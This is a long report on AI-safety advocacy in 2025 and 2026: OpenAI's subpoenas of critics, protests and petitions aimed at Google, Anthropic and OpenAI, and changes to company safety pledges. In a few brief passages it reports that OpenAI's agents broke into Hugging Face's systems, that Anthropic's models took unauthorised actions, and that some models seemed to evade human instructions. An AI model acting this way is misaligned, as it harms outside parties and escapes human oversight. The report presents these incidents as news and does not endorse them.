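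Johnston argued that OpenAI owed the public an explanation because a charity exists for its beneficiaries, and OpenAI had named all of humanity as its beneficiaries. This argument gave everyone a stake in the reorganisation, but it gave the signatories no power to enforce anything. Under the old structure, the attorneys general could enforce OpenAI's duty to its mission.

The letter's request was a good one in one respect, because OpenAI could have met it by publishing a few pages of answers. But those answers could have hurt the company badly. Two attorneys general were reviewing the deal, and Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now owned a competitor, xAI, was suing to stop it. Anything OpenAI wrote about its legal duties could have ended up before a judge.

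There is no sign that OpenAI answered the letter. The San Francisco Foundation, a charity associated with EyesOnOpenAI, had met the company's representatives some months earlier. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, said they did not answer its questions about the restructuring.

### A man at the door in Oklahoma

On the evening of 19 August, fifteen days after the letter came out, Johnston's roommate texted him that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. Johnston was in California, so OpenAI's representatives eventually emailed the documents. They were two 15-page subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) from OpenAI's lawsuit with Musk, one for Johnston and one for The Midas Project.

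OpenAI wanted to know who had funded The Midas Project, how much each donor had given and when. It also demanded all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure, any possible change to them, and possible investments in the company. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public he had talked to about the restructuring.

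That would have included the confidential sources for *The OpenAI Files* and private information about people who had signed the letter. If OpenAI had obtained the sources' names, future sources might have been less willing to talk to The Midas Project. Johnston said in an interview quoted by Futurism that it was "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address and questions for him.

Johnston found a lawyer and talked to other groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed. He learned that lawyers considered the demands unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. By 20 October, when The Verge published *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, he had avoided handing over all the documents.

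By then at least seven nonprofits had said they had received subpoenas. They included The Midas Project, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The San Francisco Foundation had already told OpenAI in person that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk.

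Johnston then tried to buy insurance against legal costs. Every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable", he told The Verge, calling this another way of constraining speech. The account is his own, and he did not name the insurers. If it is right, the subpoenas did damage whether or not he handed over any documents.

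### How the dispute became public

Most people learned about the subpoenas in October, from Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. He had kept quiet while California's legislature and governor considered SB 53, an AI safety bill Encode had worked on. After the governor signed it, Calvin described how a sheriff's deputy had come to his door with a subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

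Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted all nine demands made of Encode in *OpenAI #15*. His commentary is openly hostile to OpenAI, but he took the demands from a copy the company had released. Several were about Musk or about Meta, whose chief executive Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid for OpenAI. One was about Musk's possible involvement in the open letter. Another covered all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", not only contacts with Musk.

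Encode objected to handing over private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. A law firm represented Encode for free, which Calvin thought saved the three-person group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

Criticism came from inside OpenAI too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He accepted that Musk was "out to get us" but thought there was plenty of public material to fight him with. He wrote that OpenAI must not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew what its lawyers were doing.

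### OpenAI's explanation

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded publicly that Musk was using the courts to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit. Encode had been among the first outside groups to file a brief supporting Musk and, according to Kwon, had not fully disclosed its funders. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. The Decoder reported the same explanation from Kwon, including his statement that sending a deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure.

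Kwon also addressed The Midas Project's case. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project". He said this raised questions about their funding and possible coordination. He described broad requests for "all" documents as normal, because lawyers start wide and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. He also published Johnston's subpoena and noted that it did not mention SB 53. He added that OpenAI had not opposed that bill and had only commented on it.

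Another of OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary, gave a more general reason for asking about money. She said the public should know whether the critics' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors" worth billions of dollars, The Decoder reported.

Johnston denied that Musk had given him anything. He told The Verge that the group's tax filing showed less than $75,000 of income for the previous year, so Musk would have had to be "very thrifty about it". He said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk. *The OpenAI Files* also denies any funding or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor.

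O'Leary's point is harder to dismiss than the suspicion about Musk. Jaan Tallinn, who funded a small grant to The Midas Project, was an early investor in Anthropic. People who have invested in OpenAI's rivals fund some AI safety work, and readers of a report on OpenAI could reasonably want to know that. Tallinn's link to Anthropic is hardly evidence that the company was behind the campaign, though, and the fund that recommended the grant publishes its decisions.

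Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped with Not For Private Gain, questioned whether OpenAI could demand the information in a lawsuit about something else. He agreed that OpenAI had some right to evidence from outsiders, because it had filed its own claim that Musk was harassing it. But he said its requests had to be narrow and well founded, and he thought these were neither.

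Page also saw a problem with Kwon's reason for choosing these groups. Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case, but The Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had not. Their common link was their campaigning against the restructuring. The Midas Project had not formed as suddenly as Kwon suggested. It was about a year and a half old and had spent much of its first year on Cognition and on companies' safety policies.

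James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see how the groups' funding was relevant to the case. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

The journalist Timothy Lee disliked the subpoenas and said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way. But he thought it plausible that OpenAI's leaders had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely, rather than set out to frighten anyone. That may well explain the subpoenas' original wording, but it explains less well why Kwon still called the Encode subpoena a routine step in October, after he had read the criticism.

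### What the courts decided

The only known ruling that bears on the subpoenas came ten days after the visit to Johnston's home. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a federal magistrate judge had temporarily blocked OpenAI from gathering more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta had played in it. The judge had earlier allowed such requests but reconsidered after "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI sought.

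The ruling was about evidence on a takeover bid. It did not settle whether a small charity had to give OpenAI a list of its donors, and no court appears to have ruled on the subpoenas to Johnston and his group. Critics often cite the ruling as a rebuke to OpenAI over the nonprofits. It gives some support to their complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much, and OpenAI's demands of Encode did cover the bid and Meta.

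The dispute seems to have ended without a decision. Kwon wrote in October that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He added that the period for collecting evidence had closed, "and that's that". Johnston was subpoenaed in the same lawsuit, so the deadline presumably ended the matter for Johnston too.

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to reject his claims because he had filed them too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Musk said he would appeal. According to the Miami Herald, the judge thought an appeal might be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact for the jury.

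### The October deal and the seven questions

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. After a review of more than a year, the Delaware Department of Justice announced that the state would not object (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The two states' attorneys general had together obtained 20 concessions, which settled several of the letter's questions, although OpenAI had not answered them. The table draws mainly on a review that Not For Private Gain (2026) published the following September.

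| Subject of the question | Position after the restructuring |
|---|---|
| Legal duty to the mission | Directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions; elsewhere they may weigh profit too |
| The nonprofit's power | It appoints the company's directors and can remove them; its safety committee can stop a model's release |
| Board members' conflicts | OpenAI must have conflict-of-interest policies and, within a year, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board |
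| Profit caps | Gone; the nonprofit has shares instead, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026 |
| Commercialising AGI | The October deal let Microsoft do so until 2032 |
| The charter | The company must adopt it; critics still want to know whether it would stop competing and help a safer project that was close to AGI |
| Operating agreement | No sign that OpenAI published the old one; critics are still asking for the new contract terms on safety |

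The clearest defeat was over the profit caps. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion and gets a return of $300 billion. Under a cap of 100 times, $200 billion would have been set aside for the public, but now the investor keeps the full $300 billion. The nonprofit's shares are worth a great deal today, so the loss matters only if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, which is the case the caps were meant for.

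The best result was the rule on safety decisions, which has had some effect. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome of the restructuring "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but still a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

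The protections look weaker in practice. By September 2026 there was no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and all its members were part-time. Kolter was still the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and the deadline to name another was about two months away. OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, both of whom ran companies that were its customers. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but the critics could not tell whether it had known about earlier warning signs.

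### How much of this the campaign won

The Midas Project can claim little credit for these terms. OpenAI's biggest concession, the promise to keep the nonprofit in control, came on 5 May, six weeks before *The OpenAI Files* and three months before the open letter. The rule on safety decisions came later, but Taylor, OpenAI's chair, said the company had made several changes as a result of its talks with the two attorneys general, according to Fortune (2025). Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, also said his office had secured the concessions.

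Neither of them mentioned the Files or the letter. The officials could have withheld their consent, which is enough to explain why OpenAI bargained with them. Public criticism may have made the officials bargain harder, and some of the letter's organisers were also writing to them directly. The Midas Project's influence cannot be separated from that of the much larger coalition around it.

The subpoenas show that OpenAI had noticed its critics, but the company made no concession to the groups it subpoenaed. OpenAI's lawyers sent similar demands to a range of groups, including a large foundation, so the subpoenas are not good evidence that The Midas Project in particular worried the company.

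Johnston's rule of thumb about when companies give in leaves out what a company can do to the campaigner. If answering a subpoena cost $20,000, that would be more than a quarter of The Midas Project's income for the previous year, but negligible for a company worth $500 billion. Page called the result "an effective tax on criticism". A company that can make campaigning this expensive may not need to give in, even when the campaign is hurting it.

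The subpoenas also brought OpenAI bad publicity. They drew far more attention to The Midas Project than its work on Cognition had, and they turned some of OpenAI's own people against the company's tactics. Bell was not sure that this helped. She worried that the press would cover the subpoenas instead of who would own and govern OpenAI.

In 2024, OpenAI quickly backed down after a former employee exposed the agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising it. Those agreements threatened the shares of its staff, whom OpenAI needs. Staff had much less at stake in a demand for a small charity's emails, and this time Kwon defended the company's actions. The restructuring went through eight days after The Verge's article appeared.

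## Protests and petitions by other groups, 2025 to 2026

While The Midas Project focused on OpenAI, other groups made demands of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and their rivals. PauseAI and the AI Whistleblower Initiative wanted companies to publish documents. Hunger strikers and marchers wanted them to slow down or stop, a demand that is much harder to win by Johnston's rule of thumb.

### Google's late safety report

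Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It called the model "experimental", although anyone could use it. A six-page model card, Google's version of a system card, followed three weeks later and did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. When reporters asked whether any government had tested the model, Google would not say, although it had promised in Seoul to disclose this.

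PauseAI wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, but in this campaign it asked only that Google keep its word. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists three requests:

1. count a model as deployed once the public can use it;
2. publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models;
3. say which government agencies and other outsiders test each model, and when.

On 30 June PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Its volunteers also emailed their representatives, asking them to sign an open letter with the same three requests. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) came out on 29 August with signatures from 63 parliamentarians. Only 14 sat in the House of Commons, with 22 in the House of Lords and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. But the signatories came from at least ten parties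 and included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

A Google spokesperson responded in the press the same day, saying the company was honouring its public commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The spokesperson added that outsiders, including the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Google's models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

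PauseAI had therefore won part of its third request, since Google had refused to confirm this in the spring. PauseAI's influence is unusually clear because Google was responding to the letter. But Google conceded very little. Its spokesperson did not say when the institute had tested the model or name any other tester, and Google did not accept the definition of deployment or the timetable. Google published a longer report on the model in late June, but it had promised that report in May, before the protest.

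PauseAI borrowed several parts of the egg campaigners' method. It picked one target, Google, although Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's and OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1. Its requests were narrow, and outsiders could check whether Google had met them. It also pressed Google to keep a promise the company had already made, as campaigners do when they enforce old cage-free pledges.

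The campaign against Google lacked the steady escalation of animal-welfare campaigns. One protest and one letter two months apart gave Google little reason to expect worse if it did nothing. Google might also have doubted that giving in would end the pressure, because PauseAI would still want it to stop building frontier models. Many animal advocates also want to end egg farming, but they leave a company alone for a while once it signs a cage-free pledge. AI companies had not seen PauseAI ease off in this way after a concession.

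### Asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, supports employees who report wrongdoing at AI companies. In July 2025 it launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies at an event on Capitol Hill in Washington. A whistleblowing policy tells staff whom they can warn about a danger, how the company will investigate and what protects them from retaliation. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, the group asked companies to publish their complete whistleblowing policies, which it called Level 1. At Level 2, companies would also publish figures on how many people used the reporting system and what happened to their reports.

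AIWI argued that staff could not otherwise tell whether it was safe to speak up. It cited US Securities and Exchange Commission figures in which 95% of people who suffered retaliation had first reported their concerns internally. However, 75% of successful whistleblowers had also started internally, so the 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Still, if most people go to their employer first, the employer's promises to them matter.

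The campaign targeted six companies and had more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. OpenAI, one of the six, had already published its whistleblowing policy, according to Whistleblowing International Network's launch announcement, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*.

| Company | When the campaign began, July 2025 | What followed |
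|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published in October 2024 | Published a revised policy in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Not published | Published a partial policy in December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI | Not published | Nothing, or only fragments, by December 2025 |

Anthropic's document covers only suspected breaches of its responsible scaling policy. Other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to the company's president if the complaint is about that executive. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of how well the system works. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed this as the first such promise from a frontier developer but listed several points it still found confusing.

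AIWI did not claim credit, and wrote that Anthropic was the first company to publish "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure". That seems too generous to Anthropic and perhaps too modest about the campaign, which had been asking for this kind of document for five months. There was also some regulatory pressure, since California's governor had signed SB 53 in September, giving AI company staff new whistleblower protections. Anthropic had supported the bill, so it may have planned to publish anyway.

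Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI first published its policy nine months before the campaign, after a dispute over agreements that seemed to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators. In its notice of the January revision, OpenAI (2026) said it has the policy because it believes in "rigorous debate about AI", and did not mention AIWI. The notice says staff may report to California's attorney general, among other authorities. The Information presented the revision as OpenAI outdoing Anthropic. If that is right, the revision is a small example of the competition that egg campaigners relied on, but the other four companies had not joined in by the time Anthropic published.

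One of the companies sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said he had offered to help the company before and after the launch. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately, as a "good cop" would. The Humane League would probably have told its supporters the company's name.

AIWI came closer to the egg campaigners' method than PauseAI did. It asked companies to publish one policy, rated every company it targeted and talked to companies privately. On its campaign page, AIWI promised to "work with and commend" those that published the policy, and it did so with Anthropic. It also urged employees to ask their bosses why the policy was secret. But it had no real penalty for a company that ignored it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

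### Hunger strikes in San Francisco and London

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He had gone without food for 14 days in 2022 to get the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency, and he had helped found Stop AI, a group that used civil disobedience against OpenAI.

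Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic stop endangering people by developing AI and use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, and that Dario Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He left a letter for Amodei with a security guard, asking for a meeting, and said he would fast until he got one. Two weeks later, Anthropic had not responded publicly, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025).

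A few days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started a second hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat, but Sheremet continued. Trazzi's demand was more limited than Reichstadter's. He wanted DeepMind to stop developing frontier models if the other companies also stopped.

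The hunger strikes had named targets. Reichstadter asked Anthropic for a meeting, which would have taken about an hour, but his main demand would have ended its business. Unlike the egg campaigners, he began with the most extreme pressure and the largest demand. A hunger strike also has a natural time limit, so a company that is willing to look callous can wait for it to end. Trazzi's conditional demand lasted much longer than his fast.

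### Marches for a conditional pause

In 2026 Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, took the same demand to other companies. It wanted the chief executive of every major AI company to promise publicly to stop developing frontier models if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same, with independent auditors checking. On 21 March the group marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of protesters. The group's event page lists 189 people as having gone, but that is a count of registrations (Stop The AI Race, 2026).

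On 11 July the group marched again, this time with a dozen or so others. Trazzi expected about 200 people and quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's guess that half would come from AI safety circles and half from campaigns against data centres. One marcher, the writer Robin Sloan, would not have joined a protest against AI in general but was attracted by the "elegance" of the demand (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

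Amodei had argued that he could not slow down because America's adversaries were building the same technology. The marchers avoided this common excuse by asking only what he would do if those adversaries stopped too. By Johnston's rule, this should also make the demand easier to accept. If every rival stops, a company has much less reason to fear being overtaken, though it would still give up the growth that investors expect and run the risk that somebody cheats.

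A promise to stop if every other company stops is weaker than a cage-free pledge, which sets a date when anyone can ask where the eggs come from. Even if every chief executive made the promise, all the companies could carry on for years without breaking it, because none would have to stop before the others. Somebody would still have to propose a date and find auditors whom both American and Chinese companies would accept. Trazzi thought that universal agreement would make a pause enforceable, but it would probably just make one easier to negotiate, which is still useful.

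The group says its pressure had already worked on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. He replied "I think so", according to an account reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Stop The AI Race (2026) cited this answer in the invitation to the March protest as evidence that "public pressure works".

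The evidence is thin. Hassabis was answering a journalist four months after the hunger strike, and he made no promise. He also said that he was already on record about what he wanted and had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI approached. But the group used his answer well, telling the other chief executives that Hassabis had taken the first step and it was now their turn, much as The Humane League would tell a supermarket that its competitor had already signed.

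### What the executives said

None of the chief executives is known to have made the promise in the marchers' terms, though several came close to agreeing with the idea. According to Stop the AI Race, Amodei said at Davos that he would agree to a pause with Hassabis "right now" if coordination were possible. In June, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from having the option of a temporary pause. Philstar (2026) reported that the company wanted developers in several countries, including China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify. This is close to the marchers' proposal, but Anthropic described a pause as a desirable option, while the marchers wanted a commitment.

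In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among the companies' leaders that a slowdown might be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. According to Semafor, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and a coordinated slowdown if the body found major risks.

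Trazzi was not satisfied because the executive had said what he expected to do without committing to do it. Johnston's experience with food companies had shown that the two are different.

In September, Amodei published his own plan. He called first for independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, then for coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then for an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He said that "pacing" did not mean halting training. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf opposed letting companies police themselves, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow.

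### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably its behaviour matches what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

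The company was prepared to wait longer if necessary. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The delay is an actual slowdown, which no earlier march had won. In one respect it went further than the marchers' demand, because Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to do the same. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers were rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival was three months behind, a six-week delay would cut Anthropic's lead in half.

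In other respects, the postponement fell well short of the marchers' demand. They wanted a standing promise to stop frontier development, and Anthropic postponed one stage of one model. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He did say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is also conditional, but it depends on Anthropic's own judgement rather than on what other companies do.

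There is no good evidence that protesters caused the delay. Amodei had explained his change of mind in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that he was alarmed by an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. He added that a pause had made little sense when campaigners first proposed one in 2023, because models then were too weak to learn much from.

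The order of events supports his account, which would not settle the matter alone because executives rarely admit to giving in. Over the summer, Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported. Both pauses came much more closely after the incidents than after any march.

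Employees probably had more influence than protesters. By September the staff statement had more than 1,300 signatures. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) described the summer pauses as partly a response to the statement. The researcher who resigned, Jacob Coxon, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and thought neither was acting responsibly. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed parts of what he said.

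Amodei's account of how companies change also suggests that staff have influence. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a protester might achieve more by persuading one researcher than by embarrassing the chief executive. Reichstadter seems to have had this in mind when he hoped to find ten people of integrity at Anthropic. However, no employee is known to have said that a protest changed their mind, so this remains a guess.

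The announcement also came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which followed an $81 billion share sale. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, noted that pressure on the industry to slow down had grown in recent months because of models that seemed to evade human instructions. Protesters were part of that pressure and very likely had some effect, but Anthropic very probably had enough reason to delay without them.

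### From chief executives to politicians

By autumn the protesters were asking less of companies and more of governments. On 10 August more than 30 students had occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs saying that OpenAI had bought their senator. After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to the police report cited in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

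The organisers were the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which campaigns against AI. They said the occupation was one of many actions that month, in more than 20 states, calling on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". One organiser spoke of jobs, clean drinking water and the buying of elections. The protest took place at OpenAI, but the organisers did not ask the company to adopt any policy, so it could not have ended the protests by agreeing to one. The only tactic they used from the egg campaigns was creating an embarrassing scene at a company's door.

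On 17 September, five days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Stop the AI Race called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city. Trazzi argued for this on the grounds that Amodei and Altman had asked for government intervention and the federal government had not responded. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen protesters.

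A month later the group joined a nationwide walkout to "freeze" AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists it as a partner, along with the Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and National Nurses United. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that the protesters rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters on 20 October but wanted Congress to act.

The shift to seeking a law made sense once executives were saying in public that they could not slow down alone. A law can bind every American company at once, which removes most of the fear of being overtaken. The shift also meant giving up the main advantage of a corporate campaign, which is that one company can agree quickly without waiting for a legislature. The wider coalition brought in nurses and climate activists who might never have marched for a conditional pause, but its demand was less precise than the one that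 had impressed Sloan.

### Do confrontational groups help moderate ones?

In the 2023 proposal, Harris argued that a movement needs both radicals and moderates, partly because of the radical flank effect, in which radicals win support for moderates. Many academics who study social movements thought a radical wing was quite important for success. AI protests were polite then, but by 2026 there had been hunger strikes and arrests, and the risks of confrontation were easier to see.

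On 10 April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says that it told him yes and that he then went quiet. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, was flying to Washington to prepare for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, reporters asked her about the attack. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that critics were smearing her group by linking it to the suspect. She had already expelled Stop AI's two founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers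 told police that one of those founders was threatening to kill people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year.

Food executives confused one animal group with another. A politician who sees "Pause AI" and "Stop AI" in the same headline is likely to confuse them too, and the confusion does much more damage when the headline is about a firebomb.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has followed both groups, blamed their language as well as their tactics. She argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Her warning is fair, but it applies to quiet groups as much as to loud ones, and also to the companies, since Anthropic's own researchers say publicly that AI could kill everyone. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was wrong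 to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He pointed out that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly said that nonviolent protest gives people "something other than violence to do".

Protest may calm some people and inflame others, and there are too few cases to tell which effect is larger. The AI groups clearly lacked the cooperation that made the egg campaigns' moderate "good cops" and protesting "bad cops" useful to each other. Both wanted the same pledge, so a company could end the protests against it by signing what the moderates had offered.

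In September 2025 AIWI, a moderate group, wanted Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, while Reichstadter was on hunger strike to make the company stop building AI. He may have made AIWI look reasonable by comparison, though neither AIWI nor Anthropic ever said so. But publishing the policy would not have ended his strike. ControlAI's advertisements had the same weakness in 2023, when they attacked a company for taking the step that more moderate campaigners wanted. A confrontational group could help a moderate one much more by protesting at the four companies that had ignored AIWI and promising to leave when they published their policies.

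## A pledge dropped and a pledge tested in law, 2026

The marchers who passed Anthropic's office in March 2026 wanted the company to promise to stop if every rival stopped too. Anthropic had previously made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training in certain circumstances whatever its rivals did, but it removed that promise in late February. The same month, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring a promise in its own safety framework. OpenAI had written the framework voluntarily, but since 1 January a California law, SB 53, had required large developers to follow the frameworks they published, so the group could also accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

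### What Anthropic promised and why it stopped

In *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*, Landymore describes the core of the original 2023 policy as a promise not to train or release a system unless Anthropic could guarantee safeguards that met its own strict standards.

The third version of the policy drops that promise. The Center for AI Safety described the new approach as replacing hard commitments with voluntary restraint. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if it found that a half-trained model could help a novice make a biological weapon and that its protections against theft were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic's leaders decide what to do, and they can take into account whether a rival is close behind.

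Anthropic's main argument in the new policy was that if one careful company paused while its rivals carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate, since it had hoped that laws would eventually hold its competitors to similar rules.

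The thresholds had also proved ambiguous, so someone at Anthropic had to judge whether a model had crossed one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. This seems a better argument than the one about rivals, because a rule that rewards a company for failing to find dangers could make everyone less safe. But Anthropic could have dealt with this by keeping its promise to stop and letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

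Landymore was suspicious of the timing. On the day Anthropic announced the change, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Dario Amodei to loosen the limits on military use of Anthropic's models or face penalties. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Kaplan denied that the new policy was a U-turn, and later events suggest that it was not a concession to the Pentagon either. Anthropic kept refusing to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump said on 27 February that the government would cancel the contract, and on 5 March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". If Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy to please Hegseth, it would probably have loosened the limits on military use too.

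### Are such pledges hard to abandon?

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would "easily" discard scaling policies once they became inconvenient. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and they argued that the investors and computing firms who paid for it would not accept safety promises that cut into their returns.

Johnston replied that this was far too strong. He said companies in other industries kept expensive voluntary promises, and he thought there was a good chance that Apple would meet its target of a carbon-neutral supply chain by 2030. He argued that an AI company would find it hard to back out because it would look hypocritical and untrustworthy to the public, regulators, employees and business partners. Large organisations also build teams and habits around a policy, which are hard to undo. And a company that had used its safety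 practices to attract customers or investors might face claims of deceptive advertising or even fraud, though Johnston said he was no expert and had no examples. He would have accepted the milder conclusion that the weakness of voluntary policies was a reason to want laws as well.

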